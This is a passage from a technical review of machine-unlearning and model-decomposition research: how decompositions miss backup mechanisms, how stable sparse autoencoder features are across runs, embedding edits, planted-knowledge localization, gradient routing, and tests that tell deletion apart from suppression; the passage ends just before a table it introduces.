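Vigouroux and Sharkey propose a rough test for duplicates that a decomposition has missed. They ablate a subcomponent in the full model and in a stripped-down model that contains only the subcomponents active on the target data. If something left out of the stripped-down model does the same job, the ablation should do much less damage in the full model. They flag a subcomponent if ablating it raises the divergence by less than 0.1 in the full model and by more than 0.2 in the stripped-down one.

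The numpy example would clearly fail this test. If the list contains one of the two mechanisms and the remainder contains the other, ablating the listed mechanism raises the divergence by 0.002 in the full model and by 0.69 in the stripped-down model.

The test is reliable only when the ablation does almost no damage in the full model and measurable damage in the stripped-down model. The damage in the full model must be small because larger divergences in two different models aren't comparable. Only a small share of subcomponents meet both conditions, and the test misses partial backups. Suppose the listed mechanism adds 6 and the hidden one adds 1. Ablating the listed one lowers the probability of "np" only from 0.999 to 0.73, because the hidden one partly makes up for the loss. The divergence is still about 0.31, above the limit of 0.1, so the test doesn't flag the subcomponent.

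To check that the test works, Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a toy model with known duplicates. The model reads a number from 1 to 15 followed by an equals sign, and has to repeat the number. It has two attention layers. During training, the researchers switched each layer off at random 40% of the time, but never both at once, so each had to learn the whole task. A final matrix, which the model always needs, served as a part with no duplicate. The test flagged many of the attention subcomponents, which shows that the decomposition had missed their equivalents in the remainder.

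Results on real targets were mixed. The CSS decomposition showed some signs of hidden duplicates, so deleting its subcomponents might leave part of the ability intact. The numpy and pandas decomposition showed none, and Vigouroux and Sharkey think it captured all the relevant computation. But many of its ablations did more damage in the full model than in the stripped-down one, which violates the first condition. The deletion experiment is better evidence here because it fully suppressed the completions.

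### How far two runs agree

If a network has one correct set of components, two decompositions that start from different random seeds should both find it. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the full decomposition of their small language model with five seeds. For each vector in one run, they found the most similar vector in another run, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. They then averaged these similarities.

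| What they compared | Average best match between runs | The same before training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading directions in VPD | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Writing directions in VPD | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Whole rank-one pieces in VPD | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Transcoders trained on the model's final output | 0.44 | |
| Transcoders trained on each layer's activations | 0.81 | |

The agreement in VPD is well above chance but far from complete, since a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees. Whole pieces agree less than single directions do, because the similarity of two pieces is the product of the similarities of their two directions. Someone editing a particular piece would also need to know how well that piece matches, and an average doesn't show this, because some pieces could match perfectly and others not at all.

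The two runs of the targeted method on the numpy and pandas prompts matched much more closely, but this is an easier test because they only had to match on what the model does with two short prompts. Vigouroux and Sharkey list several reasons why runs might differ, some of them harmless.

One harmless reason is that a mechanism may need more than one rank-one piece. Take a matrix that passes two numbers through unchanged, and suppose the network always uses both:

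$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}=\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}+\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

One run might find the first split and another the second, and neither would be wrong. Deleting both pieces has the same effect in either run, but the effect of deleting only one depends on the split. The input $(2,0)$ becomes $(0,0)$ if we delete the first piece of the first split, and $(1,-1)$ if we delete the first piece of the second. So someone editing the network should treat such pieces as a group.

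Other causes are harmful. The components might reproduce the right output through a mechanism the network doesn't use, so deleting them would reveal little about the real one. Training might have stopped before the components settled. Queries and keys might also rotate together, as they may have done in the numpy and pandas runs, so that the components work with each other but no longer fit the original matrices. Adversarial masks should prevent this by mixing components with original weights, but they don't seem to do so completely.

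Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much agreement between runs matters. They suspect that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions, and they care more about faithfulness than agreement. Their table supports this caution, since the transcoders that agree best between runs reproduce the model's output less well than VPD does with the same number of active parts.

### Which sparse autoencoder features come back

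Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder many times on the same model, which gives more detailed evidence about which features recur. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 sparse autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the random starting point. They counted a feature as recurring in another run if that run had a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. They call a feature stable if it recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if it recurred in at most 5%.

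In the main setting, about 52% of features were stable and 10% unstable, with the rest in between. The shares depend on the type of autoencoder:

| Type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The type with the most stable features reconstructs the activations worst. More training improves stability only up to a point, and about 8% of TopK features were still unstable after training on 10 billion tokens.

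Losing the unstable features does little harm to the model. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because unstable features are active less often, and the model's predictions still got worse by less than when they switched off the stable ones. Unstable features tend to respond to rare surface patterns, such as fragments of words. GPT-5 predicted whether a feature was stable with 88% accuracy from the feature's automated description alone. A broad concept probably depends mostly on stable features, but a narrow target such as one unusual name might not.

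A feature can fail to recur from run to run even if it corresponds to something real. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Autoencoders found the other 80 in nearly every run. They also found roughly the right plane for the 20, but each run split it into different directions, so the features found there recurred only about a quarter of the time. The unstable features in GPT-2 likewise span much the same subspace in every run. Someone editing the model could in principle remove that whole subspace instead of one direction in it, but the subspace covers roughly 60% of the activation space, so removing it would severely damage the model.

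The features found also depend on the amount of training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compares autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. In one type of autoencoder, only 2.2% of the features closely matched a feature of the large run after training on 5 million tokens, and 28.9% did after 50 million. Reconstruction at these sizes was already close to that of the large run. These runs differ in data as well as random seed, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the GPT-2 ones.

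Two features can match moderately and still have very different descriptions. In one pair from the study, with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, one feature was described as medical words, particularly about cancer, and the other as mathematical expressions and code. This is a single pair from an autoencoder, but VPD's average match between runs is in the same range.

### Pieces of the wrong size

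A component can also be real and reproducible but narrower or broader than the concept to be deleted. In feature splitting, for example, a general numpy feature might split into separate features for import lines, function calls and tutorials. Someone who tests only import lines would find and delete the first, leaving the model's knowledge of numpy intact in the other two settings. Several features with similar directions and overlapping descriptions are a sign of splitting.

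Bushnaq and colleagues measured splitting by comparing decompositions of different sizes. In a small transcoder, 57.0% of features had more than one match in a transcoder eight times as large. For VPD, the figure was only 2.7% at the same size ratio. But a match required a cosine above 0.5 between writing directions, and two VPD runs of the same size average only 0.48, so part of the low figure may reflect poor agreement between runs. VPD's stable count of subcomponents is better evidence that it avoids splitting.

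Absorption is a related fault, in which a concept's main feature doesn't activate on some cases because other features represent them instead. Suppose a sparse autoencoder has a feature for Python libraries in general and another for numpy. The sparsity penalty rewards using fewer active features, so the numpy feature's direction can come to include what all libraries have in common, and the general feature then doesn't activate on numpy. Deleting the general feature to remove all knowledge of libraries would miss numpy, and deleting the numpy feature would also remove the fact that numpy is a library. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* finds that more training data doesn't reliably reduce absorption. Someone editing the network can look for absorption by checking whether the general feature fails to activate on obvious examples of its concept.

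In weight decompositions, merging is the greater worry. Suppose one mechanism reads direction $V_1$ and another reads $V_2$, and both write the same direction $U$. Their sum still has rank one:

$$UV_1^\top+UV_2^\top=U(V_1+V_2)^\top$$

A limit on rank can't separate two mechanisms that add up to a rank-one matrix, even if one is for numpy and the other for something unrelated. Deleting the merged piece removes both. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a theoretical network in which 64 separate mechanisms fit into layers only 21 neurons wide, with groups of eight that each add up to a rank-one matrix. VPD's penalty on frequently used subcomponents is meant to split such groups, but Bushnaq and colleagues don't claim that it always does.

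Merging on narrow target data can do a different kind of damage. Suppose two mechanisms always work together in the target data, each reading a value of 1, and the decomposition combines them into one piece:

$$(U_1+U_2)\cdot\tfrac12(V_1+V_2)^\top$$

On the target text, this piece writes $U_1+U_2$, exactly as the two mechanisms did. On other text where the first mechanism reads 1 and the second reads 0, the piece writes $\tfrac12(U_1+U_2)$. Deleting it there removes half of the first mechanism's output and also subtracts $\tfrac12 U_2$, which the second mechanism never wrote. The targeted method also uses ordinary text, which should make such a piece less likely or give it a high importance outside the target. An editor should therefore check importance scores on general text.

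### Weights that the search left out

A search can't find anything in weights it doesn't cover. Bushnaq and colleagues left out the embedding and unembedding, which are the same matrix in their model. That matrix contains about 39 million of the model's 67 million weights, so more than half were never decomposed. Many other methods also skip the embeddings. For example, the usual forms of RMU, CRISP and PISCES edit only MLP layers.

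Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, tested what this omission costs. Their method, EMBER, splits the embeddings of tokens from text about a concept, along with tokens from general text, into directions that small groups of tokens share. "Harry", "Hogwarts" and "wand" might share one, for example. EMBER keeps the directions that are much stronger in tokens found only in the concept's text, and asks a language model to check that the tokens fit the concept. It then changes each affected embedding $e_t$ to

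$$e_t-\delta\sum_{i\in F}Y_{i,t}\,z_i$$

where $F$ is the set of selected directions $z_i$, $Y_{i,t}$ is how strongly direction $i$ appears in token $t$, and $\delta$ sets the strength of the edit. The edit changes at most 174 tokens per concept, under 0.14% of the vocabulary.

They removed 18 concepts, including Harry Potter, World War II and cannabis, using existing methods with and without EMBER. The table gives accuracy in percent on four-choice questions, where guessing would score 25%. Each cell shows the result without EMBER, then with it. The last column comes from a relearning test.

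| Model and method | Removed concept | Similar topics | Removed concept after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, RMU | 43.4 → 29.9 | 72.4 → 80.8 | 56 → 47 |
| Gemma-2-2B, CRISP | 32.9 → 29.2 | 70.9 → 82.0 | 55 → 42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RMU | 22.8 → 22.2 | 78.0 → 81.6 | 70 → 47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CRISP | 36.9 → 26.9 | 76.6 → 79.2 | 76 → 52 |

RMU without EMBER already reduced Llama's accuracy on the ordinary test to the level of guessing, so that test gives almost no sign that anything is missing. The difference appears only after relearning. In every case, less of the concept came back when the embeddings were edited too, and the models also kept more knowledge of similar topics. EMBER did less well when the models had to write their own answers. Llama edited with RMU then got 8.1% of the concept questions right with EMBER and 4.2% without it, compared with 67.1% before any edit.

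EMBER alone also works to some extent, lowering Llama's accuracy from 84.4% to 45.8%. Adding random noise to the same tokens lowered it only to 76.9%, so the direction of the edit matters. Suslik and colleagues conclude that embeddings hold some of the knowledge. But the facts may still be in place, and later layers may need these directions to recognize a name before they can look up facts about it. Either explanation fits Gemma's behavior after one edit, when it answered a question about Prince Harry correctly but requested more context when asked for the main character of Harry Potter.

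The side effects of removing a concept fall mainly on closely related words. After Suslik and colleagues removed Valentine's Day from Llama with EMBER and an MLP edit, the model could still describe the scent of a rose. But it defined romance as a musical style and answered a request for a romantic movie with repetitive gibberish.

EMBER does not edit the unembedding, because even small changes to it badly damaged the model's writing. In a model that originally used the same matrix for the embeddings and the unembedding, such as Gemma, the unembedding is still a copy of the original embeddings. Suslik and colleagues point out that someone with the weights could undo the edit by copying it back. The edited tokens also came from English text, so the concept may still be accessible through its name in another language.

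## What is gained when the location is known

Searches for the components behind a concept can fail in many ways, so it would help to know how much a perfect search would improve edits. Researchers can measure this by training new knowledge into weights they chose. They then know its location for certain and can compare an edit there with an edit elsewhere.

### Localization methods against random choice

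Lee and colleagues first tested whether existing localization methods beat a random choice. They used TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, with 10% of the authors to forget. Three methods ranked value vectors, the fixed vectors that neurons add to the residual stream, by their relevance to the authors to forget. The Activations method uses how strongly a neuron fires and how long its vector is. MemFlex and WAGLE use gradients to look for vectors that matter for the forget set but can be changed with little effect on the retain set. The researchers then trained only the top 10% of vectors with NPO, and repeated this with a random 10%.

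Any unlearning method can forget more by doing more damage, so results at a single stopping point can mislead. Lee and colleagues therefore blended the original and unlearned weights in varying proportions, which gave a series of models from no unlearning to full unlearning. For each model they measured extraction strength, the share of an answer that the model can complete correctly once a prompt supplies the beginning. If it needs the first two of ten tokens, the extraction strength is 0.8. Plotting forgetting against retention gives a curve, and a larger area under it means a better trade-off. They also measured the logarithm of forget quality at 95% of the original utility. Higher is better in every column:

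| Vectors trained | Llama 3.1 8B, area | Llama 3.1 8B, log forget quality | OLMo 2 7B, area | OLMo 2 7B, log forget quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | −14.9 | 0.582 | −14.1 |
| Activations | 0.522 | −16.8 | 0.542 | −14.4 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −16.0 | 0.508 | −16.5 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.6 | 0.517 | −15.2 |

The random choice did better in every comparison. Lee and colleagues had adapted MemFlex and WAGLE to rank whole vectors, which may have put both methods at a disadvantage, so they tested WAGLE in three more ways. WAGLE led by 0.005 in area when they trained only 5% of the vectors, and again when they replaced NPO with RMU, but its forget quality was worse both times. In its original form, which ranks single weights, WAGLE did worse than the random choice on both measures.

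These results fit with those of Hase and colleagues, who found causal tracing a poor guide to which layer to edit. But these results don't show that location is irrelevant, because the three methods may have picked the wrong vectors.

### Facts planted in a tenth of the value vectors

To rule that out, Lee and colleagues planted the facts themselves:

1. Fine-tune all of a model's weights on the authors it should keep. This model has never seen the other authors, so it is the ideal result of unlearning.
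2. Pick 10% of the value vectors at random, and train only those on the authors to forget.
3. Unlearn these authors by changing only the planted vectors. Separately, unlearn them by changing only a different random 10%.

They did this in both models with five random seeds and four losses: NPO, RMU, a weighted form of gradient ascent, and DPO, which here trains the model to prefer answers like "I don't know". Knowing the location made almost no difference. The planted vectors did better in nine of the 16 comparisons and the other vectors in seven, and every p-value was above 0.3. The areas under the curve differed by 0.018 or less on average. Five seeds can't rule out a small advantage, but a large one would probably have shown up. A repeat with NPO on synthetic personal records gave areas of 0.482 for the planted vectors and 0.473 for the others, with a p-value of 0.44.

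It may seem odd that editing the wrong vectors works so well, but it is easy because an MLP layer's output is a weighted sum of its value vectors. Suppose a question about an invented author activates neuron 1 with strength 2 and neuron 2 with strength 1, and planting the fact added a vector $d$ to $v_1$. Unlearning that may change only neuron 2 can subtract $2d$ from $v_2$:

$$2\,(v_1+d)+1\,(v_2-2d)=2v_1+v_2$$

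On this question, the layer's output is now exactly what it was before planting, but $v_1$ still contains $d$. A prompt that activates only neuron 1 would bring back the planted vector, and a prompt that activates only neuron 2 would produce an unwanted $-2d$.

The planted location would be very useful for a different kind of edit, restoring saved values. Step 2 changed only the planted vectors, so anyone who had saved their old values could put them back and recover the ideal model exactly. Nobody has such a copy for a fact that a model learned in ordinary training. Without one, an editor has to find new values by training on outputs, which don't uniquely determine those values.

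### Personal data planted in single weights

Boglioni and colleagues planted knowledge on a larger scale and reached a more optimistic conclusion. They continued pretraining two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on ordinary text mixed with documents and questions about 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the weights, scattered over most of the network. Text about a person could update only the weights of that person's group, while ordinary text updated all weights. Three groups supplied the forget set and the other three the retain set. When each group had only 1% or 2% of the weights, the models failed to memorize enough of the data.

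After unlearning, they scored every weight by how much it had changed, or by related measures such as whether the change reversed the one made by planting. The localization score is the probability that a random weight from the forget groups scores higher than a random weight from elsewhere. A method that ignores location gets 0.5, and a perfectly precise one gets 1. They reported each method's localization score under the measure that favored it most.

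The table compares three existing methods with an oracle, which uses gradient difference but can change only the weights of the forget groups. The columns for forgotten data (email addresses) and kept data show the percentage of answer tokens that the model still predicts correctly.

| Model and method | Forgotten data | Kept data | Change in MMLU, points | Localization score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
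| 1B, AlphaEdit | 63.2 | 58.8 | +0.1 | 0.500 |
| 1B, MemFlex | 36.8 | 98.0 | −1.5 | 0.500 |
| 1B, SimNPO | 17.7 | 100 | −1.8 | 0.515 |
| 1B, oracle | 1.6 | 100 | −1.2 | 0.915 |
| 7B, AlphaEdit | 37.1 | 69.2 | +0.2 | 0.500 |
| 7B, MemFlex | 1.6 | 100 | −1.5 | 0.500 |
| 7B, SimNPO | 9.8 | 100 | −28.8 | 0.512 |
| 7B, oracle | 1.6 | 100 | −1.5 | 0.911 |

The oracle can change only the weights at the known location, so its localization score is necessarily high. Its three other scores are more informative, and they are excellent. But in the larger model, MemFlex matched all three with a localization score no better than chance. MemFlex did cause hidden damage, because the model's top choices for the kept data were still right but it gave the full answers almost zero probability.

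The more important test came after unlearning, when Boglioni and colleagues briefly trained each edited model to answer questions about other invented people, who were in neither the forget set nor the retain set. They then asked each model about 100 forgotten people, 200 times per person, and counted how many people's details came out at least once. Models edited with AlphaEdit or MemFlex leaked many people's email addresses, those edited with SimNPO leaked fewer, and the oracle leaked the fewest. Boglioni and colleagues conclude that precise edits are more likely to erase knowledge than to hide it.

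The results include exceptions. For phone numbers and driver's license numbers, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the oracle did, although its localization score was only about 0.51. With MemFlex, the larger model leaked no phone numbers. So an imprecise edit can still survive this attack, at least for some kinds of data.

### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

Both results could be right, because the two groups measured different things. Lee and colleagues judged unlearning by the edited model's outputs and didn't train the model further. As the example with two neurons shows, an edit in the wrong place can give the right outputs while the planted information stays in the weights. The advantage that Boglioni and colleagues report is clearest after further training, when such information could reappear in the outputs. Location may therefore matter little for a model's outputs immediately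 after unlearning, but more for what the model can recover.

The two groups also planted the knowledge differently. Lee and colleagues used whole value vectors and froze everything else while the model learned the facts. The neurons' reading directions therefore stayed the same, and for almost any question, other active neurons in the same layer could probably cancel the planted ones. Boglioni and colleagues used single weights in both attention and MLP layers, and training on ordinary text kept changing the rest of the network during planting. Both setups may differ from normal training, where nothing confines a fact to chosen weights.

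However, the oracle experiment doesn't show whether location caused its success, because Boglioni and colleagues report no run of gradient difference on a random set of weights of the same size, or on all the weights. The oracle might have done well because of its particular loss and settings, or because restricting training to any small set of weights limits side effects. Like the oracle, MemFlex trains the model away from the forget answers and toward the retain answers, but it weights the two differently and has to locate the parts of the network to change. MemFlex also trained for 20 epochs, while the oracle and SimNPO, which leaked least on email addresses, each trained for 200.

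Lee and colleagues tested a random set of equal size, but without the attack. In a decisive experiment, researchers would plant the data, unlearn it with the same loss in the weights that store it, in an equally large random set, and in all weights, and then try to bring it back in each case. Guo and colleagues found that edits to fact-lookup layers survive relearning better, which suggests that knowing the location would help, but they didn't know for certain where their models stored the facts.

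### Choosing the location during training

Another approach is to decide where a model will store a concept before it learns it. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this by changing backpropagation, the procedure that works backwards from the loss to calculate how each weight should change. Their method multiplies the gradient by a factor $\alpha$ at chosen points in the network, and the factor depends on the text:

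$$\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial v}=\sum_u \alpha_{vu}\,\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial v}$$

Here $v$ is any intermediate value in the network, and the sum covers the values $u$ that the network computes directly from it. Setting every $\alpha$ to 1 gives ordinary training, while setting one to 0 blocks the learning signal along its connection. The model still processes the text with all its weights, but training updates only the chosen parts.

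To remove a concept, Cloud and colleagues add extra neurons to a model, train it from scratch while routing the concept's text to those neurons, and then delete them. Brief further training on retained text repairs the damage. In a test on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, they routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology text and by 1.94 on general web text. After 32 steps of repair and a short attempt to reteach virology from two documents, the loss was still 0.18 above its original value on the biology text, but only 0.03 above it on the general text. Most of the increase on biology text remained when they excluded the 20 routed words from the calculation, so the deletion had affected more than those words.

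Cloud and colleagues call this spread to related text absorption. In another model, they routed only the word "California" to a single coordinate of the residual stream, and that coordinate also came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento. They propose that the routed part learns something that is also useful for related text. This reduces the model's errors on that text, which weakens the gradients that would have trained other weights to learn the same thing.

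### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version, selective gradient masking. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on the English Wikipedia and chose biology as the concept to remove. In each block of the model, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons for biology. Training then depended on the article:

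| Article | Weights in use | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled as biology | All | Reserved weights only |
| A random 10% of the other articles | All but the reserved weights | All but the reserved weights |
| The remaining articles | All | All |

After training, setting the reserved weights to zero removes the model's knowledge of biology. The model learned to work without those weights from the articles in the middle row. The models with planted personal data had no such training. Ordinary text had trained the planted weights along with all the others, so setting them to zero would probably have damaged much more than the personal data.

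The original version of gradient routing blocks gradients at the activations, whereas selective masking lets all gradients flow and then discards those of the weights to be protected. A neuron computes an activity $a$ and writes $a\,v$ to the residual stream. Blocking the gradient at $a$ protects the neuron's input weights, but training on the biology text still changes its value vector $v$. The block also stops the gradient from reaching earlier layers through this neuron, which disturbs their training. Selective masking avoids both problems.

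### What the removal costs

Shilov and colleagues compared their method with two ways of filtering the training data. A weak filter left out only biology articles, while a strict one also left out medicine, chemistry and earth science. They expressed each loss as a compute penalty. A penalty of 5% means that an ordinary model would have reached the same loss with 5% less training compute. A good removal has a high penalty on biology and low ones elsewhere:

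| Method | General knowledge | Related fields | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | −10% | 7% | about 95% |
| Strict filter | −15% | 67% | about 95% |
| Selective masking | 5% | 38% | 99% |

The filters have negative penalties on general knowledge, meaning it improved, because the compute they saved was used to train on more general text. Selective masking removed the most biology knowledge but reduced knowledge of related fields much more than the weak filter did. Shilov and colleagues consider this worthwhile because, at any given loss on retained text, their model had less biology knowledge than the filtered ones.

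The method also makes biology hard to learn. Before the deletion, the model's penalty on biology was already 85%, so a developer keeping a full version for trusted users would have a poor biology model. A looser variant, which reserves more neurons and lets biology articles update some shared weights, reduced this penalty to 30%. After deletion, the variant's penalty on biology was 88%, so it removed less than the original method.

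The removal was hard to undo. Shilov and colleagues trained each model further on a mixture of biology and other text until it matched an ordinary model on biology. A model edited with RMU after training needed 50 steps. The selectively masked model needed 350, the same as the strictly filtered model and slightly more than the weakly filtered model, which needed 325. Those 350 steps contained about 92 million tokens of biology, roughly two-thirds as many as the original training data contained.

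Part of this robustness might come from the masked model being slightly worse in general. To make the comparison fairer, Shilov and colleagues stopped training the filtered models early, when their general loss matched the masked model's. The masked model still took about as long as the weakly filtered one to relearn biology, but it recovered faster at first. The researchers suspect that the method removes some biology knowledge only superficially.

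### What mislabeled text does

Routing biology text has an advantage over simply leaving it out of training when the labels miss some of it. A filter removes only the labeled articles, so the unlabeled ones train the whole model. With routing, absorption sends much of what the model learns from the unlabeled articles to the reserved weights.

Shilov and colleagues measured this with children's stories in English and Spanish, where Spanish was the concept to remove. They deliberately left some Spanish stories unlabeled, and defined leakage as

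$$\text{leakage}=\frac{\text{Spanish tokens that give an ordinary model the same loss}}{\text{unlabeled Spanish tokens in training}}$$

In one run, 144 million tokens of Spanish had no label. After deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, so the leakage was about 0.7%. For a data filter, leakage is 100% by definition. In the largest model, which had 64 million parameters, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabeled. Smaller models leaked more. The gradients from unlabeled Spanish text changed the reserved weights most in proportion to those weights' size.

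When the researchers varied both kinds of labeling error, filtering matched masking at removing Spanish only if the labels caught every Spanish story. But masking left the model worse at English than filtering did under most conditions. Spanish is also easy to target because it has many words that English text never uses. Biology on Wikipedia is a more realistic case, because a classifier labels whole articles and misses the biology in an article about medicine.

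These experiments used very small models and measured only loss, not whether anyone could still get dangerous help from them. Shilov and colleagues expect the method, like filtering, to fail if a user supplies the missing information in the prompt.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to several topics and larger models. They gave a model separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, so a developer can switch each topic on or off. With complete labels, one training run gave about the same results as training five separate models on filtered data. This held from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, although they trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes.

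With complete labels, a simpler method also worked about as well as routing. It trained low-rank adapters for each topic on top of a frozen model that had never seen those topics. Routing did better when Roland and colleagues removed half the labels. On the topics they had switched off, the routed model then performed like an ordinary model trained with 60% as much compute, compared with 85% for both filtering and adapters. Routing therefore removed more knowledge of those topics than the other methods did, but the model still knew a good deal about them.

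Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) extended gradient routing to post-training in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. They used removable adapters on frozen models with up to 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning and up to 32 billion in supervised fine-tuning.

All these methods require someone to name the concept before the model learns it, so they can't remove an unexpected concept from an existing model. Roland and colleagues also warn that if an unwanted ability overlaps heavily with ones worth keeping, it may be impossible to separate them.

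### Separation without a known location

Selective masking gives a model a known location for biology, and it also makes the model's representations of biology more distinct from its other representations. Wybitul and colleagues used this side effect to make their six models with different degrees of entanglement. They masked gradients as Shilov and colleagues did, but only for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the training steps. They never deleted the reserved weights, and they applied unlearning methods afterwards without supplying the location of those weights.

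To check that the models differed, the researchers averaged the final layer's activations over each article, using 1,024 articles per group, and measured how far apart the groups were. By three measures, biology moved away from the retained topics as the share of masked training grew. The largest change came between 40% and 60%, which split the six models into a more entangled set and a more separated set. The retained topics and the fields closest to biology also moved apart, but only a quarter to a third as much.

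When unlearning had raised the loss on biology by 0.4, the separated models had suffered roughly four times less damage to retained text under both weighted gradient ascent and RMU. Under RMU, however, the damage was so small that the absolute difference was tiny, and the model with 20% masking did as well as the separated group, which would not be expected from the entanglement measures. The third method, weight divergence regularization, trains on retained text while pushing the weights as far as possible from their original values. It did only 1.3 times less damage in the separated models, with overlapping error ranges.

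The fields closest to biology had the same fourfold difference under weighted gradient ascent. Under RMU, the models showed no clear order there.

The experiment gives stronger evidence that entanglement makes unlearning more harmful than it does for the size of the effect. Masking makes biology harder to learn, so the most separated models had probably learned less of it before unlearning. Wybitul and colleagues measured each model's losses relative to its own starting point, which corrects for different starting levels but not for any difference in how easily the remaining knowledge can be removed.

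## Testing whether the concept is gone or only suppressed

An edited model that never writes "np" after "import numpy as" may have lost the abbreviation or may only be suppressing it, and it takes several tests to tell which. Most of these tests need a control model that never learned the concept, because even that model guesses some answers correctly and learns the concept with training.

### Six tests and their controls

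| Test | What a pass shows | What a failure shows | What to compare with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts about the concept, with rewordings and other formats | These ways of asking no longer produce the answer | At least one route to the answer still works | The control model's score, which may be above zero |
| Related knowledge | The edit was narrow | The edit damaged parts that other topics share | The control model, because some nearby knowledge may depend on the concept |
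| General ability | The edit did no broad damage | Low scores on the concept may only reflect a broken model | The original model |
| Internal readout: a small classifier, called a probe, looks for the concept in the activations | This kind of probe finds no trace | The information is still present, whether or not the model uses it | The same kind of probe on the control model |
| Restoration: undo a suspected block and test again | This particular repair doesn't bring the concept back | The rest of the mechanism still works | The same repair on the control model, and inputs without the concept |
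| Brief relearning | The concept returns no faster than a newcomer would learn it | Some of the old knowledge survived | The same training on the control model |

The test's result depends on the format of the prompts. Suslik and colleagues note that PISCES, which edits the vectors that neurons write, was designed to stop a model from generating text about a concept, and that its strength is clearest when models write their own answers. Another model stopped writing French after a single edit but still understood it. The prompts for numpy should therefore ask the model to explain programs as well as complete import lines.

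### A signal hidden below a threshold

*Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) studied suppression in networks small enough to trace every signal. Each network compresses 16 features into four numbers and then reconstructs the features, with a ReLU at the output. Two features, A and B, point in exactly opposite directions in the compressed space, so erasing B's direction also harms A. In a test on 30 networks, this erasure more than doubled the error on A.

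The researchers instead trained the networks to stop reporting B. Training could change only the output weights and the biases, which are constants added to the raw scores before the ReLU. Suppose B at full strength adds 0.5 to its own raw score, A subtracts 0.5 from it, and training has lowered B's bias from −0.1 to −0.6:

| Input | Raw score for B | Output | Output with the old bias | Output if we drop the minus sign |
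|---|---|---|---|---|
| B only | −0.1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| A only | −1.1 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Neither | −0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

The suppressed network always outputs 0, but its raw score is still highest when B is present. Restoring the old bias makes this visible. Dropping the minus sign also raises the output on B, but raises it more on inputs without B, so it recovers nothing useful.

The real networks behaved the same way. Samanta and colleagues measured how often an input with B got a higher output than one without it, where 0.5 is chance. Across 100 networks, the score was 0.505 after suppression and 0.815 after they restored the one bias. Dropping the minus sign gave 0.159. Both repairs would have passed a test that used only inputs containing B.

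The result changed when training could also alter how the networks compressed their inputs. Restoring the bias then had no effect (0.501), and a linear probe of the compressed numbers scored 0.511, close to chance. A more flexible probe, built from decision trees, still scored 0.722, compared with 0.931 before suppression. Adding a little noise reduced that score to 0.502, so the remaining trace was fragile. A probe's failure therefore shows only that this kind of probe can't detect the concept, not that the concept is gone.

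Samanta and colleagues also found why the trace of B had faded. They trained suppressed networks on only the other 15 outputs. B's weights in the compressing layer shrank from a length of 0.2 to 0.0025, because B's signal interfered with those outputs. When they removed B from the inputs, its weights didn't change. Training on retained data may therefore weaken a suppressed concept, but in this case only if the concept still occurs in that data. The networks are tiny, and the repair requires a saved copy of the old bias, so the experiment shows what suppression can look like but doesn't establish how common it is in language models.

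### Restoring features in image classifiers

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, used sparse autoencoders to test whether a removed class could be restored in larger networks. They took a vision transformer pretrained on a large image collection, fine-tuned it on ten classes, and removed one class with each of twelve procedures. They picked autoencoder features that were active mainly on the removed class. Switching these features off in the original model lowered accuracy on that class by more than 80 points and hardly affected the other classes.

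To restore a feature in an unlearned model, they ran the same image through the original model and moved the feature's activity towards the original value:

$$\hat a=a_{\text{unlearned}}+10\,(a_{\text{original}}-a_{\text{unlearned}})$$

If the activity was 3 originally and 1 after unlearning, this gives 21, far above the original value. The table shows percent accuracy on the removed class, gas pumps, after restoration at three depths. All five models scored 0 before restoration.

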